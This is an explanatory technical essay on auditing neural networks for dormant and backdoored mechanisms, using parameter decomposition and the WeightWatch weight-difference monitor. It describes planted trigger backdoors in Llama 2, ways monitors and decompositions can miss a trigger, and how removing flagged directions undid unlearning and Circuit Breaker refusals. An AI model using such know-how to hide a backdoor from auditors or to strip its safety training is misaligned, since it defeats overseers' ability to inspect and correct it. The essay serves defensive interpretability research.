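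An auditor may also have information that the losses don't use. In these examples, anyone can separate w₃ from w₄ by looking at the columns of W, because each feature has its own coordinate. Deeper in a network, features are usually directions that don't line up with the coordinates. An auditor who suspected a particular trigger could run the network on it to find its direction and then check what R writes in response, but that would mean supplying the missing input.

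### What might break the tie

The simplicity loss is the only one of the three attribution-based losses that differs between A and B. With its power p set to 1, each active part adds 1 to the loss in A and 1.41 in B. With p = 0.9, the amount in B falls to 1.37, which is still higher than in A.

If a dead component is available, this difference should keep dormant weights out of the active components. Only the faithfulness loss acts on a dead component, so training can't settle until the sum is exact. The faithfulness loss then no longer affects the active components, but the simplicity loss still shrinks any dormant weights in them. As it does, the faithfulness loss moves those weights into the dead component. Without a dead component, the active components have to hold column 3 or leave an error in the sum.

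The simplicity loss leaves out the dead components, and including them would not help to sort them. In the example with two withheld features, the dormant parts each have a singular value of √2 in both versions of R, so the penalty is the same. If w₄ is (1, 0) instead, the correct parts have singular values of 1.41 and 1, which add up to 2.41. Splitting R by singular value decomposition gives 1.62 and 0.62, for a total of 2.24, so the penalty would be lower for a split that mixes the two mechanisms.

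Later methods dropped this penalty. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues limited every subcomponent to rank one instead, partly because penalising singular values had made components too small. This fixed the shrinkage but also removed the reason to prefer A to B.

The 2026 version of the method restores some pressure to separate mechanisms, but only if they are active. Bushnaq and colleagues motivate the change with a theoretical network that has 64 circuits in layers 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight circuits share the same starting or ending neurons, and the sum of each group still has rank one. Only one circuit is active at a time, so a component that merges a group is needed exactly when one of its eight circuits is active. Minimality alone therefore does not favor splitting the groups, even though the data activates every circuit.

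To discourage merging, the loss includes a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. For a subcomponent that is fully important at s positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to s · log₂(1 + s). A merged subcomponent used at 8 positions scores about 25.4, while two separate ones used at 4 positions each score about 18.6 in total, so splitting the merged subcomponent lowers the penalty. A dormant mechanism is used at 0 positions, so the penalty does not favor either attaching it to a subcomponent used at 8 positions or keeping it separate, since both score about 25.4.

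If dead subcomponents were included, the procedure for grouping subcomponents into larger components would always favour merging them. Naming an active group takes log₂ k bits, where k is the total number of groups. Merging two groups that are never active reduces k by one and adds no bits elsewhere.

Training might still favour one division over another. If each component is a free vector of weights, the gradient of the faithfulness loss for every component is proportional to the same gap between W and the current sum, so plain gradient descent makes the same correction to all of them. Two dead components that start from zero would each end up with half of R. If they start from random values N₁ and N₂, they end at R/2 + (N₁ − N₂)/2 and R/2 − (N₁ − N₂)/2, so they differ only because of their random start.

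In practice, Braun and colleagues build components from pairs of vectors u and v, and the gradient for each vector depends on the other. When both vectors start small, plain gradient descent increases a pair fastest along the direction where the gap is largest. This can break the tie, but not necessarily in favour of the real mechanisms. With w₃ = (1, 1) and w₄ = (1, 0), the strongest direction mixes the two features, with weights of 0.85 on feature 3 and 0.53 on feature 4. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, may behave differently.

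The 2026 training procedure first divides the weights without using any data. Bushnaq and colleagues spend 400 steps minimising only the error in the sum of the subcomponents, then train for 400,000 steps with all the losses. The later steps can reshape subcomponents along directions that occur in the data, but the losses that depend on data give no gradient for what a subcomponent reads along a direction that never occurs.

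Even active subcomponents vary with the random seed. Vigouroux and Sharkey cite comparisons of full-data decompositions of the four-block model that differed only in seed. When the subcomponents were matched as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.51 for reading directions. They list several possible causes, including incomplete training and the freedom to mix the pieces of a higher-rank mechanism. An auditor could repeat a decomposition with several seeds, and if R stayed the same while the dead components changed, the auditor should not interpret those components individually.

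Weights shared between layers may also provide evidence. The pentagon network uses the same column for feature 5 in both of its matrices. Even if feature 5 never occurs, the other features still reach that column in the second matrix, so it might be possible to tell from the data where the column belongs.

The objective sometimes constrains the mechanism for an input that never occurs. The fifth column is 1.62 times the sum of its two neighbours, w₁ and w₄, so a decomposition could include it in the parts for those features. The part for feature 1 would become w₁(e₁ + 1.62e₅)ᵀ. When only feature 1 is on and the network runs with only this part, output 5 receives 1.62 before the bias, although the target network outputs zero there. The minimality loss would penalise this error.

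The shared weights rule out one way of hiding column 5, but the decomposition can still hide it in the parts for the other four features. The five columns of a regular pentagon sum to zero, so w₅ = −(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄), and the decomposition can use w₁(e₁ − e₅)ᵀ and the corresponding parts for features 2, 3 and 4. Turning on feature 1 then sends −1 to output 5, which the ReLU correctly changes to zero. The simplicity loss would still be lower with a separate part for feature 5, and ablating inactive parts in certain combinations could expose the hidden column by pushing output 5 above zero.

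### Preserving a mechanism and separating it

The best argument for parameter decomposition here is that the components must add up to the network's weights. An exact decomposition therefore keeps the link from a trigger to a hidden behaviour, whereas the sparse dictionaries for the Gaperon models lost it. If someone later supplies the trigger and runs all the components together, the behaviour will appear.

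When the active parts are clean, the auditor can also use this guarantee without understanding R, by deleting it. This removes every mechanism whose input direction never occurs and does not change the output on any input in the dataset. In the example with four features, features 3 and 4 would then write nothing, and features 1 and 2 would work as before. But deleting R also removes harmless abilities that the dataset does not use.

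The guarantee applies only if the sum is exact, and a small average error can still be large enough to contain a mechanism. At the end of the 2026 decomposition, the squared difference between the subcomponents' sum and the language model's weights averaged 0.0000024 per weight, or roughly 68 in total over about 28 million weights. A rank-one matrix with a singular value of about 8 could therefore be missing from the subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues make the total exact by keeping the difference for each weight matrix as an extra piece called a Δ-component. A dormant mechanism might be in a Δ-component, in dead subcomponents or partly in active ones.

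Vigouroux and Sharkey use a similar piece, the Δ-component, to hold everything outside their target data. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, pulls dead subcomponents towards zero, so whatever the active subcomponents don't contain ends up in the Δ-component. This removes the arbitrary dead subcomponents but leaves the dormant mechanisms together in one undivided matrix.

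Requiring the components to sum to the original weights does not favor separating the mechanisms, because the undivided matrix W also meets that requirement. If a correct division and one that mixes mechanisms have exactly the same loss, a larger decomposition or longer training on the same data gives no reason to choose the correct one. An auditor can separate two dormant mechanisms only with inputs that activate one without the other, or with an assumption about what the weights of a real mechanism look like.

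## Stochastic decomposition and its toy-model evidence (June 2025)

Five months after the attribution-based method appeared, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced its gradient estimates with actual ablation. Their stochastic method scales down pieces of the network by random amounts during training and penalises any change in the output. Ablation can open a closed gate, so the method can detect some evidence about dormant mechanisms that gradients miss.

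### Random masks

The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents U_c V_cᵀ, where V_c is the direction a subcomponent reads and U_c is the direction it writes. Subcomponents take far less memory than attribution-based components, each of which is as large as the whole network. In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the matrix leading into the neurons has 50,000 weights, but each of its subcomponents takes 1,050 numbers to store.

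On each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which measures how much of it must remain for the output to stay the same. At g = 0.95, up to 5% of the subcomponent can be removed, and at g = 0, all of it can be removed.

Finding g exactly would require trying every combination of ablations, so the method trains a small neural network for each subcomponent, usually with 16 hidden neurons, to predict it. Each predictor's only input is its subcomponent's inner activation, h = V_c · a, where a is the vector of activations entering the matrix.

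Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the mask lies between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 is always left unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be scaled by any value from 0 to 1.

| Loss | What it penalises | Effect on a subcomponent that no input needs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Keeps the sum correct |
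| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output with random masks in every matrix | Removes whatever disturbs the output on the data |
| Layerwise reconstruction | The same, with masks in one matrix at a time | The same |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents | None once g reaches 0 |

Without the minimality loss, the predictors could set every g to 1, and the masks would have no effect. The minimality loss lowers g until ablation starts to damage the output, and the resulting errors then reshape the subcomponents. The loss has a small weight, 0.003 for the pentagon network and 0.00001 for the network with 50 neurons, because too large a weight would distort the subcomponents.

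Random masks also expose filler. In the earlier two-neuron example, one component moves the computation from neuron A to the unused neuron B, and a filler component makes up the difference in the weights. If the filler has g = 0 and its masks are r in the first layer and s in the second, the network outputs [rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)]x, which averages x/2 instead of x.

*Making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes a more tempting way to cheat. A two-by-two identity matrix needs two rank-one pieces. But a larger set of pieces, pointing in directions around a circle, could approximately copy any input with just one piece active, as long as the predictors activated the piece aligned with the input. These pieces don't sum to the identity, so the decomposition would need filler to make up the difference, and the random masks would turn the filler on.

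Random sampling rarely finds some errors. For example, an error that appears only when five particular masks all fall below 0.1 will show up in only one draw in 100,000. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also search for the most damaging masks in their 2026 version.

### What changes for unused weights

In the attribution-based method, only the faithfulness loss acted on components that were never selected. In the stochastic method, gradients reach almost every subcomponent on every input, because even those with g = 0 are randomly turned on. A dead subcomponent therefore can't hold weights that matter on the data, because randomly masking it would make the output fluctuate.

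But these gradients act only along directions that occur in the data, because the reconstruction losses give V_c a gradient that is a multiple of the incoming activations a. In the earlier three-feature layer, where feature 3 never occurs, suppose a dead subcomponent has V = (0.2, 0, 1). When feature 1 is on, a = (1, 0, 0), so the gradient can change the 0.2 but not the 1. Training can therefore remove the subcomponent's response to feature 1, but the reconstruction losses don't change its response to feature 3.

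Random masks therefore clear active mechanisms out of dead subcomponents without clearing dormant weights out of active ones.

The size of a dead subcomponent alone shows little about whether it holds anything. When the data covers every feature, spare subcomponents shrink to almost nothing, even though no loss penalises their size directly. They shrink because anything they contribute to the output is noise. Along a direction that never occurs in the data, spare subcomponents contribute nothing to the output, so two of them can keep large opposite weights that cancel in the sum.

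A mechanism in superposition may slightly affect the model's computation even on data that lacks its feature, because its direction overlaps with others. Bushnaq and colleagues advise keeping reconstruction losses no larger than such interference could plausibly cause. A decomposition that meets this standard can still have errors as large as the mechanism's effect, so that effect is weak evidence about where the mechanism's weights belong.

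Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, use a related method that has no faithfulness loss and decomposes gradients instead of weights. They pair each input with another chosen at random and compute the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference between the two outputs. They then look for directions in weight space such that each gradient is approximately a combination of just a few of them.

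On a superposition network with five features, the method found one direction per feature and rebuilt the gradients with 19% error. On a network that outputs mixtures of ten inputs, the error was 6.4%, and the mixing coefficients that Chrisman and colleagues read from the directions matched the true ones with r² = 0.92. On one attention block of a small language model, the error was 40%.

A weight that reads a direction absent from the data, or that feeds only a ReLU that never activates, has zero gradient on every input. This method doesn't require its directions to include such a weight, so its result can omit a dormant mechanism, whereas a faithful decomposition at least contains the mechanism somewhere.

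### Results on toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same superposition networks as Braun and colleagues, plus two versions with an identity matrix in the middle. As before, the cosine measures how well the recovered columns match the true ones in direction, and the length ratio compares their lengths.

| Network | Cosine, attribution-based | Cosine, stochastic | Length ratio, attribution-based | Length ratio, stochastic |
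|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with hidden identity | – | 1.000 | – | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with hidden identity | – | 1.000 | – | 1.031 |

The shrinkage almost disappeared. In the five-feature network, the method had 20 subcomponents available and used five, one for each column. The other 15 had negligible weights. The result held across random seeds and required less tuning than before.

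The identity matrix tests whether a method keeps splitting a mechanism when it has more components than it needs. Sparse dictionaries tend to do this, so a larger dictionary finds more, narrower features. The stochastic method again had 20 subcomponents and used two for the two-by-two identity, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. Bushnaq and colleagues could not get a correct decomposition of these networks with the attribution-based method.

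In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. The attribution-based method had also split the matrix leading out of the neurons into 100 parts, but the stochastic method found 50 subcomponents there, and a single input feature made many of them important at once. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that these subcomponents form one part of rank 50 that covers the whole matrix, and that the attribution-based method's split came from a badly chosen number of active components.

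This conclusion depends partly on the weight of the minimality loss. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the weight too high, the output matrix also split into roughly one part per function. But the importance values then fell far below 1 and the reconstruction errors grew, which is a good reason to reject that split. When they set the weight too low, a single feature made several subcomponents of the input matrix important.

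In the comments on the LessWrong post by Bushnaq and colleagues, a reader objected that the method had found nothing interesting, because the inputs to the first matrix didn't need to share dimensions and the method didn't split the second matrix. One of the developers replied that a network usually does best by using its output matrix as a single linear map, since reading out each function separately would add a lot of noise. In that case, the developer said, a decomposition should show the single map. The developer also agreed that the network was a worse test than they had hoped, given the later finding that it probably doesn't compute in superposition.

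If output matrices in larger networks work the same way, part of a hidden behaviour's weights would belong to a component that is active on every input. A decomposition might isolate the weights that detect the trigger, but an auditor could not remove the matching output weights by deleting a component.

The method also worked on functions spread over several layers. It decomposed a two-layer network and a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 functions. The three-layer network was deeper than the attribution-based method could decompose. These results varied with the random seed.

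Bushnaq and colleagues ran every decomposition on the input distribution used to train the target network. Each feature appeared between 600,000 and 8 million times, depending on the network, so these experiments do not test whether the method can find mechanisms that its data never activates.

### A gate that never opens

Random masks can reveal something about the earlier neuron that fires only when "quartz" and "ledger" appear in the same text. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for the two words, and write the −1.5 as a weight on an input x₀ that is always 1. The neuron then computes

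ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5x₀)

The value inside the ReLU would be 0.5 if both words occurred together. They never do in the decomposition dataset, so the value is either −1.5 or −0.5 and the neuron always outputs zero.

A decomposition might put the −1.5 in one part and the weights for x₁ and x₂ in another. Take an input with x₁ = 1, and suppose the second part is fully on while the first has a mask r. The neuron then outputs ReLU(1 − 1.5r), which is positive whenever r is below 2/3. Its average over r is

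∫₀^{2/3} (1 − 1.5r) dr = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3

The correct value is zero. If the second part has its own random mask, the average falls to 1/9, which is still an error. The decomposition could avoid the error by giving the −1.5 part an importance of at least 2/3. But the only input to this part's predictor is x₀, which never changes, so the importance would be the same on every input, and the minimality loss would penalise it each time.

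If the three weights instead stay together in one part with a mask r, the neuron computes ReLU(−0.5r) on the same input, which is zero for every r from 0 to 1. The part can have an importance of zero on every input without causing any error. The losses are therefore lower for an intact part that is never active than for a split that separates the −1.5 from the other weights, which is evidence about a mechanism that never operates on the data.

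The losses rule out only splits in which some combination of masks opens the gate. For example, with the weights for x₀, x₁ and x₂ listed in that order, the row (−1.5, 1, 1) also equals (−0.75, 0.75, 0.25) + (−0.75, 0.25, 0.75). Each of these pieces keeps the gate closed on every input in the data, whatever the masks, so this split also has no loss.

The protection disappears if the −1.5 is a bias instead of a weight on x₀. Bushnaq and colleagues treat biases as a separate component that is always active instead of decomposing them, so no mask reduces the −1.5. The neuron then computes ReLU(r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ − 1.5), which is zero for all masks because x₁ and x₂ never occur together. The weights for x₁ and x₂ can therefore go into separate parts without changing the neuron's output.

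They can also go into active subcomponents. If x₁ also feeds a neuron that the data uses, the subcomponent that carries x₁ to that neuron can carry it to the dormant neuron too. The same can happen without a bias if other neurons need x₀, because the subcomponent that reads x₀ would then be active on every input and could hold the −1.5.

The neuron's output weights are undetermined in each of these cases. The neuron outputs zero on all the data, so it is a missing direction for the next matrix, and any part of that matrix can include weights that act on it. At best, a decomposition would isolate the trigger for a hidden behaviour but not its effect. The sparse dictionaries for the Gaperon models had the opposite problem.

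If a hidden mechanism has a single dedicated neuron, an auditor could find it without a decomposition by noticing that the neuron never fires and reading its output weights from the original matrix. That doesn't work when the hidden mechanism shares its neurons with other mechanisms.

The software also lets masks fall slightly below zero, on the reasoning that a subcomponent that doesn't affect the output can usually shrink past zero without harm. But when a neuron's gate is closed, a negative mask reverses the sign of its pre-activation. A mask of −0.02 turns −0.5 into 0.01, so the neuron fires weakly. This causes a tiny error that would not occur if the direction were missing.

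In the comments under the LessWrong post, a reader asked about a similar mechanism, a layer that recognises more word pairs than it has dimensions. The developer's first thought was that the method should find one component per pair, firing only for that pair, in at least one of the layer's matrices. The neuron above detects a pair that never occurs, so it would lack the examples that normally separate one detector from the rest.

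### Importance functions on new inputs

Even if a dormant mechanism gets its own subcomponent, the importance predictor may fail to mark that subcomponent as important when the trigger appears. No input in the dataset required the subcomponent, so the predictor has learned only to output zero for it.

If the subcomponent reads only a feature that never occurs, its inner activation h is zero on every input. The gradient for each predictor weight that multiplies h is proportional to h, so those weights keep their random initial values. Training can adjust only the predictor's other parameters, which determine its output at h = 0.

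Near zero, the predictor might then behave like −0.5 + kh, with k depending on the random starting values. If the trigger gives h = 1 and k is 2, the result is 1.5, which the method clips to an importance of about 1. If k is 0.2, the result is −0.3, which is clipped to about 0. The sign of h is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both U and V leaves the subcomponent unchanged. If k is 2 but the same trigger gives h = −1, the result is −2.5 and the importance is about 0.

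In the closed-gate example, the intact part has h = −1.5 or −0.5 on the data and h = 0.5 on the trigger. The part's predictor has learned to return zero for the two negative values, and its output for 0.5 is an extrapolation.

A wrong prediction of importance doesn't change the weights, but a monitor that relied on it could miss the trigger. An explanation built only from the subcomponents predicted to be important would leave out the mechanism.

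An auditor can better check a new input by watching h itself for values outside the range seen on the dataset, or by ablating the subcomponent on that input to see whether the output changes. Both checks still require the dormant mechanism to have its own subcomponent.

Vigouroux and Sharkey report one encouraging result about the predictors, from the targeted version of their method. They decomposed only three of the 100 functions in the 50-neuron network, and the importance network did not wrongly activate the three subcomponents on other inputs. But it had been trained on those inputs, so the result shows only that it avoids false activations on familiar data. An auditor would worry more about it failing to activate a relevant subcomponent on unfamiliar data.

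### Toy experiments with withheld features

The run on one feature of the pentagon network, which left the other four columns unsorted, comes closest to a direct test of dormant mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated it with their targeted method, training on feature 2 as the target and on ordinary data as a second stream. The method found exactly one subcomponent in each matrix, and the one in the identity matrix covered only the direction that feature 2 uses. When they targeted features 1, 2 and 3, the method recovered the whole identity matrix, because those features span both of its dimensions.

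In the experiment with three of 100 functions, the targeted method recovered the three correct subcomponents in the input matrix. It needed as few as five available subcomponents instead of at least 100, and about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. The mechanisms for the other 97 functions ended up in the Δ-component, which did not separate them. The second stream contained inputs for those functions, so the data still activated their mechanisms.

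Vigouroux and Sharkey also planted a mechanism that a decomposition might miss for a different reason. They trained a tiny transformer to copy a number from 1 to 15 using two attention layers. During training, they switched each layer off 40% of the time, but never both at once, so each layer learned to copy the number on its own, and either one is enough when both are on.

To look for missing duplicates, the researchers removed each active subcomponent from the full network and, separately, from a version containing only the active subcomponents. If removal has little effect in the full network but causes a clear error in the reduced one, something outside the active set probably performs the same function. Many of the attention subcomponents showed this pattern. The decomposition had left duplicates in the Δ-components because it could reproduce the output without them. Decomposition can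 therefore miss a mechanism even when the data contains its inputs, if another mechanism produces the same result.

No published toy experiment appears to have planted a conditional behaviour, withheld its trigger from the decomposition's data and checked whether the behaviour received its own part. To tune the method on a network whose mechanisms are unknown, Bushnaq and colleagues propose inserting a known one, such as an identity matrix in a language model, and checking whether the decomposition recovers it. This procedure would be easy to adapt by inserting a conditional mechanism and withholding its trigger from the data.

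### Induction heads and GPT-2

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the stochastic method to transformers. It changed the importance predictors so that a subcomponent's importance at one token can depend on other tokens. The word "bank" may matter in one place in a sentence and not in another, and a predictor that sees only the local activation might not be able to tell the difference. But a predictor that uses other tokens can also encounter more kinds of unfamiliar input, so the extrapolation problem remains.

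The first target was a two-layer transformer that learns an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. The decomposition used one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the token to be copied. It reproduced the network's output closely, but the attention pattern in the first layer differed noticeably from the original, probably because training scored only the final token, so attention at positions that don't affect that token could change without penalty.

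Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents, a 99% reduction in size from the whole model. Suppressing one or two directions in the first feed-forward layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other sentence.

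The 99% reduction mostly reflects the choice of data, since two sentences leave nearly everything GPT-2 has learned unused. Christensen and Smith found that this much unused capacity can also make the decomposition misdescribe the active mechanisms. It can write new mechanisms into components that the original model doesn't use on these sentences, then reproduce the model's answers with fewer active parts. For example, a few new subcomponents in the last layer could output "golf" directly, without the steps GPT-2 uses to reach that answer.

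To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of layers at a time and left the rest of GPT-2 intact. The layer containing an invented shortcut is then not always in use, and the shortcut may clash with the original weights elsewhere. They also expect the problem to shrink on larger datasets, where an invented mechanism would cause errors on the other examples.

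## Finding fine-tuned behaviour from weight differences (August 2025)

An auditor who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning (further training on new data) can subtract the old weights from the new ones to isolate what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitoring method, WeightWatch, uses this difference to choose what to monitor without running the model on any input.

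### From two sets of weights to a list of directions

In each layer of a transformer, WeightWatch uses the matrix that writes the attention block's output and the matrix that writes the feed-forward block's output. For each one, it computes

ΔW = W_post − W_base

where W_post holds the fine-tuned weights and W_base the earlier ones. It then applies singular value decomposition to ΔW and keeps the 20 writing directions with the largest singular values. In a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, each of these matrices has up to 4,096 such directions.

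While the model is in use, WeightWatch measures the cosine similarity between the activation at each token and each chosen direction, and records the lowest and highest values so far for each direction. It flags a conversation if any value falls more than 0.01 outside the range for that direction. It then widens the range to include the new value, so it may not flag a second use of the same trigger.

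Monitoring needs data to establish the normal ranges. Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 ordinary chatbot conversations in their backdoor tests. The conversations don't have to contain the trigger, and the method works better if they don't.

If n similar conversations arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting the highest value for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an odd conversation tends to be extreme in many directions at once.

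### What the base model removes

For example, a layer might have three input features and two outputs. Before fine-tuning, feature 1 adds 10 to the first output and feature 2 adds 8 to the second. An attacker's fine-tuning makes feature 3, the trigger, add 1 to the first output. The first row of the weight matrix changes from (10, 0, 0) to (10, 0, 1), and the second row stays at (0, 8, 0).

Singular value decomposition splits the new matrix into two parts. The larger part reads feature 1 with a weight of 0.995 and feature 3 with a weight of 0.0995, so the backdoor looks like a minor component of an ordinary mechanism. The difference ΔW has a single nonzero entry, which belongs to the backdoor, so its decomposition has only one part, which reads feature 3 and writes to the first output.

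Zhong and Raghunathan give a reason to expect something similar in real training. When a matrix receives the activation vector v, a step of gradient descent changes the matrix by some vector times vᵀ. Repeated steps on the same v add up to a rank-one change that responds to v. A decomposition trained on ordinary text gets no gradient along a trigger direction that the text lacks, but the attacker's training did produce a gradient along that direction, and ΔW still contains the resulting change. An auditor can therefore use a trace of the attacker's data without having the data. Real fine-tuning involves many inputs and usually a more complicated optimiser, so ΔW also contains changes unrelated to the backdoor.

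The reading side of the difference can also be informative, and *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) uses it for image generators. The squared size of the change in a layer's output is the sum of σⱼ²(vⱼ · z)², where z is the input, vⱼ is a reading direction of ΔW and σⱼ is its singular value. Fine-tuning doesn't change the layer's output for an input at right angles to every vⱼ, so the vⱼ narrow down where a trigger could be. WeightWatch instead monitors the writing side, where a change has its effect.

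Many other ways of comparing two models use activations and need more data. In one method that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews, researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder in stages on both models and both sets of data. They then look for features that appear only when the fine-tuned model runs on the fine-tuning data, so an auditor without that data can't make the comparison.

### Planted backdoors

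Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on versions of Llama 2 7B that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. Some came from earlier work and had been trained with either LoRA, which trains a low-rank addition to the weights, or reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the others by updating all the weights. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that raised an alarm before and after the model replied, along with false alarms on ordinary conversations.

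| Training | Trigger | Flagged before reply | Flagged after reply | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
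| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the result in the third row is weak because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", often occur in ordinary conversations. When they retrained the model with rarer words, the rate before the reply rose to 52.5%, but the rate after it rose only to 69.7%. Common words therefore don't seem to be the whole explanation, although the retrained model was also somewhat incoherent.

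The results for the models with all weights updated are much better than in an earlier version of the paper, where the rates after the reply were about 99%, 56% and 73%. Zhong and Raghunathan had trained those models on a small, inconsistent dataset, which made the models' answers incoherent, and they later retrained them on new data they had generated. The earlier figures are still relevant because an auditor can't choose how carefully an attacker trains.

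The backdoor was also a large part of what fine-tuning taught the model, because half of the new dataset's 1,252 examples were copies of the other half with trigger text added. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples among many ordinary ones, the backdoor might fall outside the top 20 directions.

The models trained on poisoned feedback are a harder test. Zhong and Raghunathan compared them with the original Llama 2, from before its training as an assistant, so ΔW included changes from safety training as well as from the backdoor. In one of these models, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others ranked only twelfth by size in its matrix, which was still high enough to make the list.

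Tests on these five models also show how much the base model contributes. In one, Zhong and Raghunathan applied singular value decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone. In another, they kept the base model but measured only the overall size of the difference between the two models' activations.

| Poisoned-feedback model | Directions from ΔW | Directions from W_post alone | Size of activation difference |
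|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 19.8% |
| False alarms on ordinary conversations | Below 2% | About 10% | About 2% |

Without the base model, detection was no better than chance on the first model, even with many more false alarms allowed. Having the base model isn't enough on its own either (last column), because safety training also changes activations, and for some of these models it changes them more than the backdoor does. On the second model, the size measure flagged 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. WeightWatch could distinguish the effects of safety training from those of the backdoor by dividing the difference into directions.

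But a high detection rate doesn't mean that any direction matches a mechanism. WeightWatch raises an alarm when just one of more than a thousand directions leaves its normal range, and that can happen even if the direction mixes a backdoor with several other changes. WeightWatch also leaves out the matrices that compute attention patterns, though these matrices may help to detect a trigger.

### Removing a direction

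Zhong and Raghunathan got more direct evidence about what some directions do by removing them from the activations of models whose developers had trained them to forget a subject or withhold harmful answers (unlearning). WeightWatch flagged 91% of replies to questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of replies to harmful requests in a model called Circuit Breaker. It flagged only 36% in Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

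Removing the flagged directions nevertheless restored much of Zephyr-RMU's lost score on a test of hazardous biology. The score had fallen from 63.7 to 31.2, and removing the directions raised it to 56.2 with almost no effect on general knowledge. This required a looser alarm threshold, which flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations. With Circuit Breaker, starting the model's answer with an agreeable phrase had never produced harmful content in a standard test, but it did so 82% of the time when Zhong and Raghunathan also removed the directions.

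The Harry Potter model recovered only partly. In one example, removing two directions made it name Harry Potter again, but it attributed the books to R.L. Stine and described a character as native to an invented planet. A direction can therefore be enough to detect a behaviour without containing all the weights behind it.

### Released models

An open-ended audit is closer to the problem of finding a dormant mechanism, because nobody has told the auditor what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan compared three released assistants, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with their base models. The directions again came from the weights alone, but to learn what each direction does, they ran a million conversations through each assistant and collected those with the highest and lowest values for that direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words.

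Qwen had 26 directions with summaries that mentioned emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. In a separate test on 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen also used them most, in 50% of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. All three assistants had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. About 0.1% of OLMo's published fine-tuning data concerned Midjourney, so the method can pick up a small part of the training data.

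It can also miss a larger part of the fine-tuning data. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's, but no summary mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a subject may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. Another possible explanation is that some directions mix several functions, as one from Llama does in their appendix. Two of its ten conversations, including the most extreme along that direction, concerned Chinese politics, but the others included programming help, a Japanese menu and a question about the First World War. The short summary mentioned only that the texts stopped mid-sentence.

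Singular vectors are likely to produce such mixtures because there are too few of them for every feature in superposition to have its own. If fine-tuning adds two mechanisms that read or write overlapping directions, singular value decomposition blends them even after a perfect subtraction.

The audit could not establish whether these assistants have backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that it can't detect one unless a trigger appears among the million conversations. The list might well include a direction for a backdoor, but without the trigger, the conversations with the most extreme values along that direction would be unrelated to the backdoor.

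*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter, a small addition to the weights, that lets a fine-tuned Qwen model answer questions about its own weight difference. The method relies on examples of other weight differences instead of searching for inputs that activate the hidden behaviour.

### Decomposing the difference

WeightWatch shows that an auditor can isolate a useful direction without a decomposition dataset if something else separates it from the rest of the network. Here, comparison with the base model provides most of that separation. The same idea could help parameter decomposition, although it wouldn't remove the need for data.

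Suppose an auditor keeps W_base fixed and decomposes only ΔW, applying random masks to its subcomponents. On text without the trigger, the backdoor's part of ΔW is still dormant, and the losses still don't determine how to separate it from other dormant changes. But ΔW contains fewer dormant changes than the full weights contain dormant mechanisms. If a matrix contains a hundred dormant mechanisms and fine-tuning added two, dividing the remainder leaves 2 values undetermined instead of 9,900.

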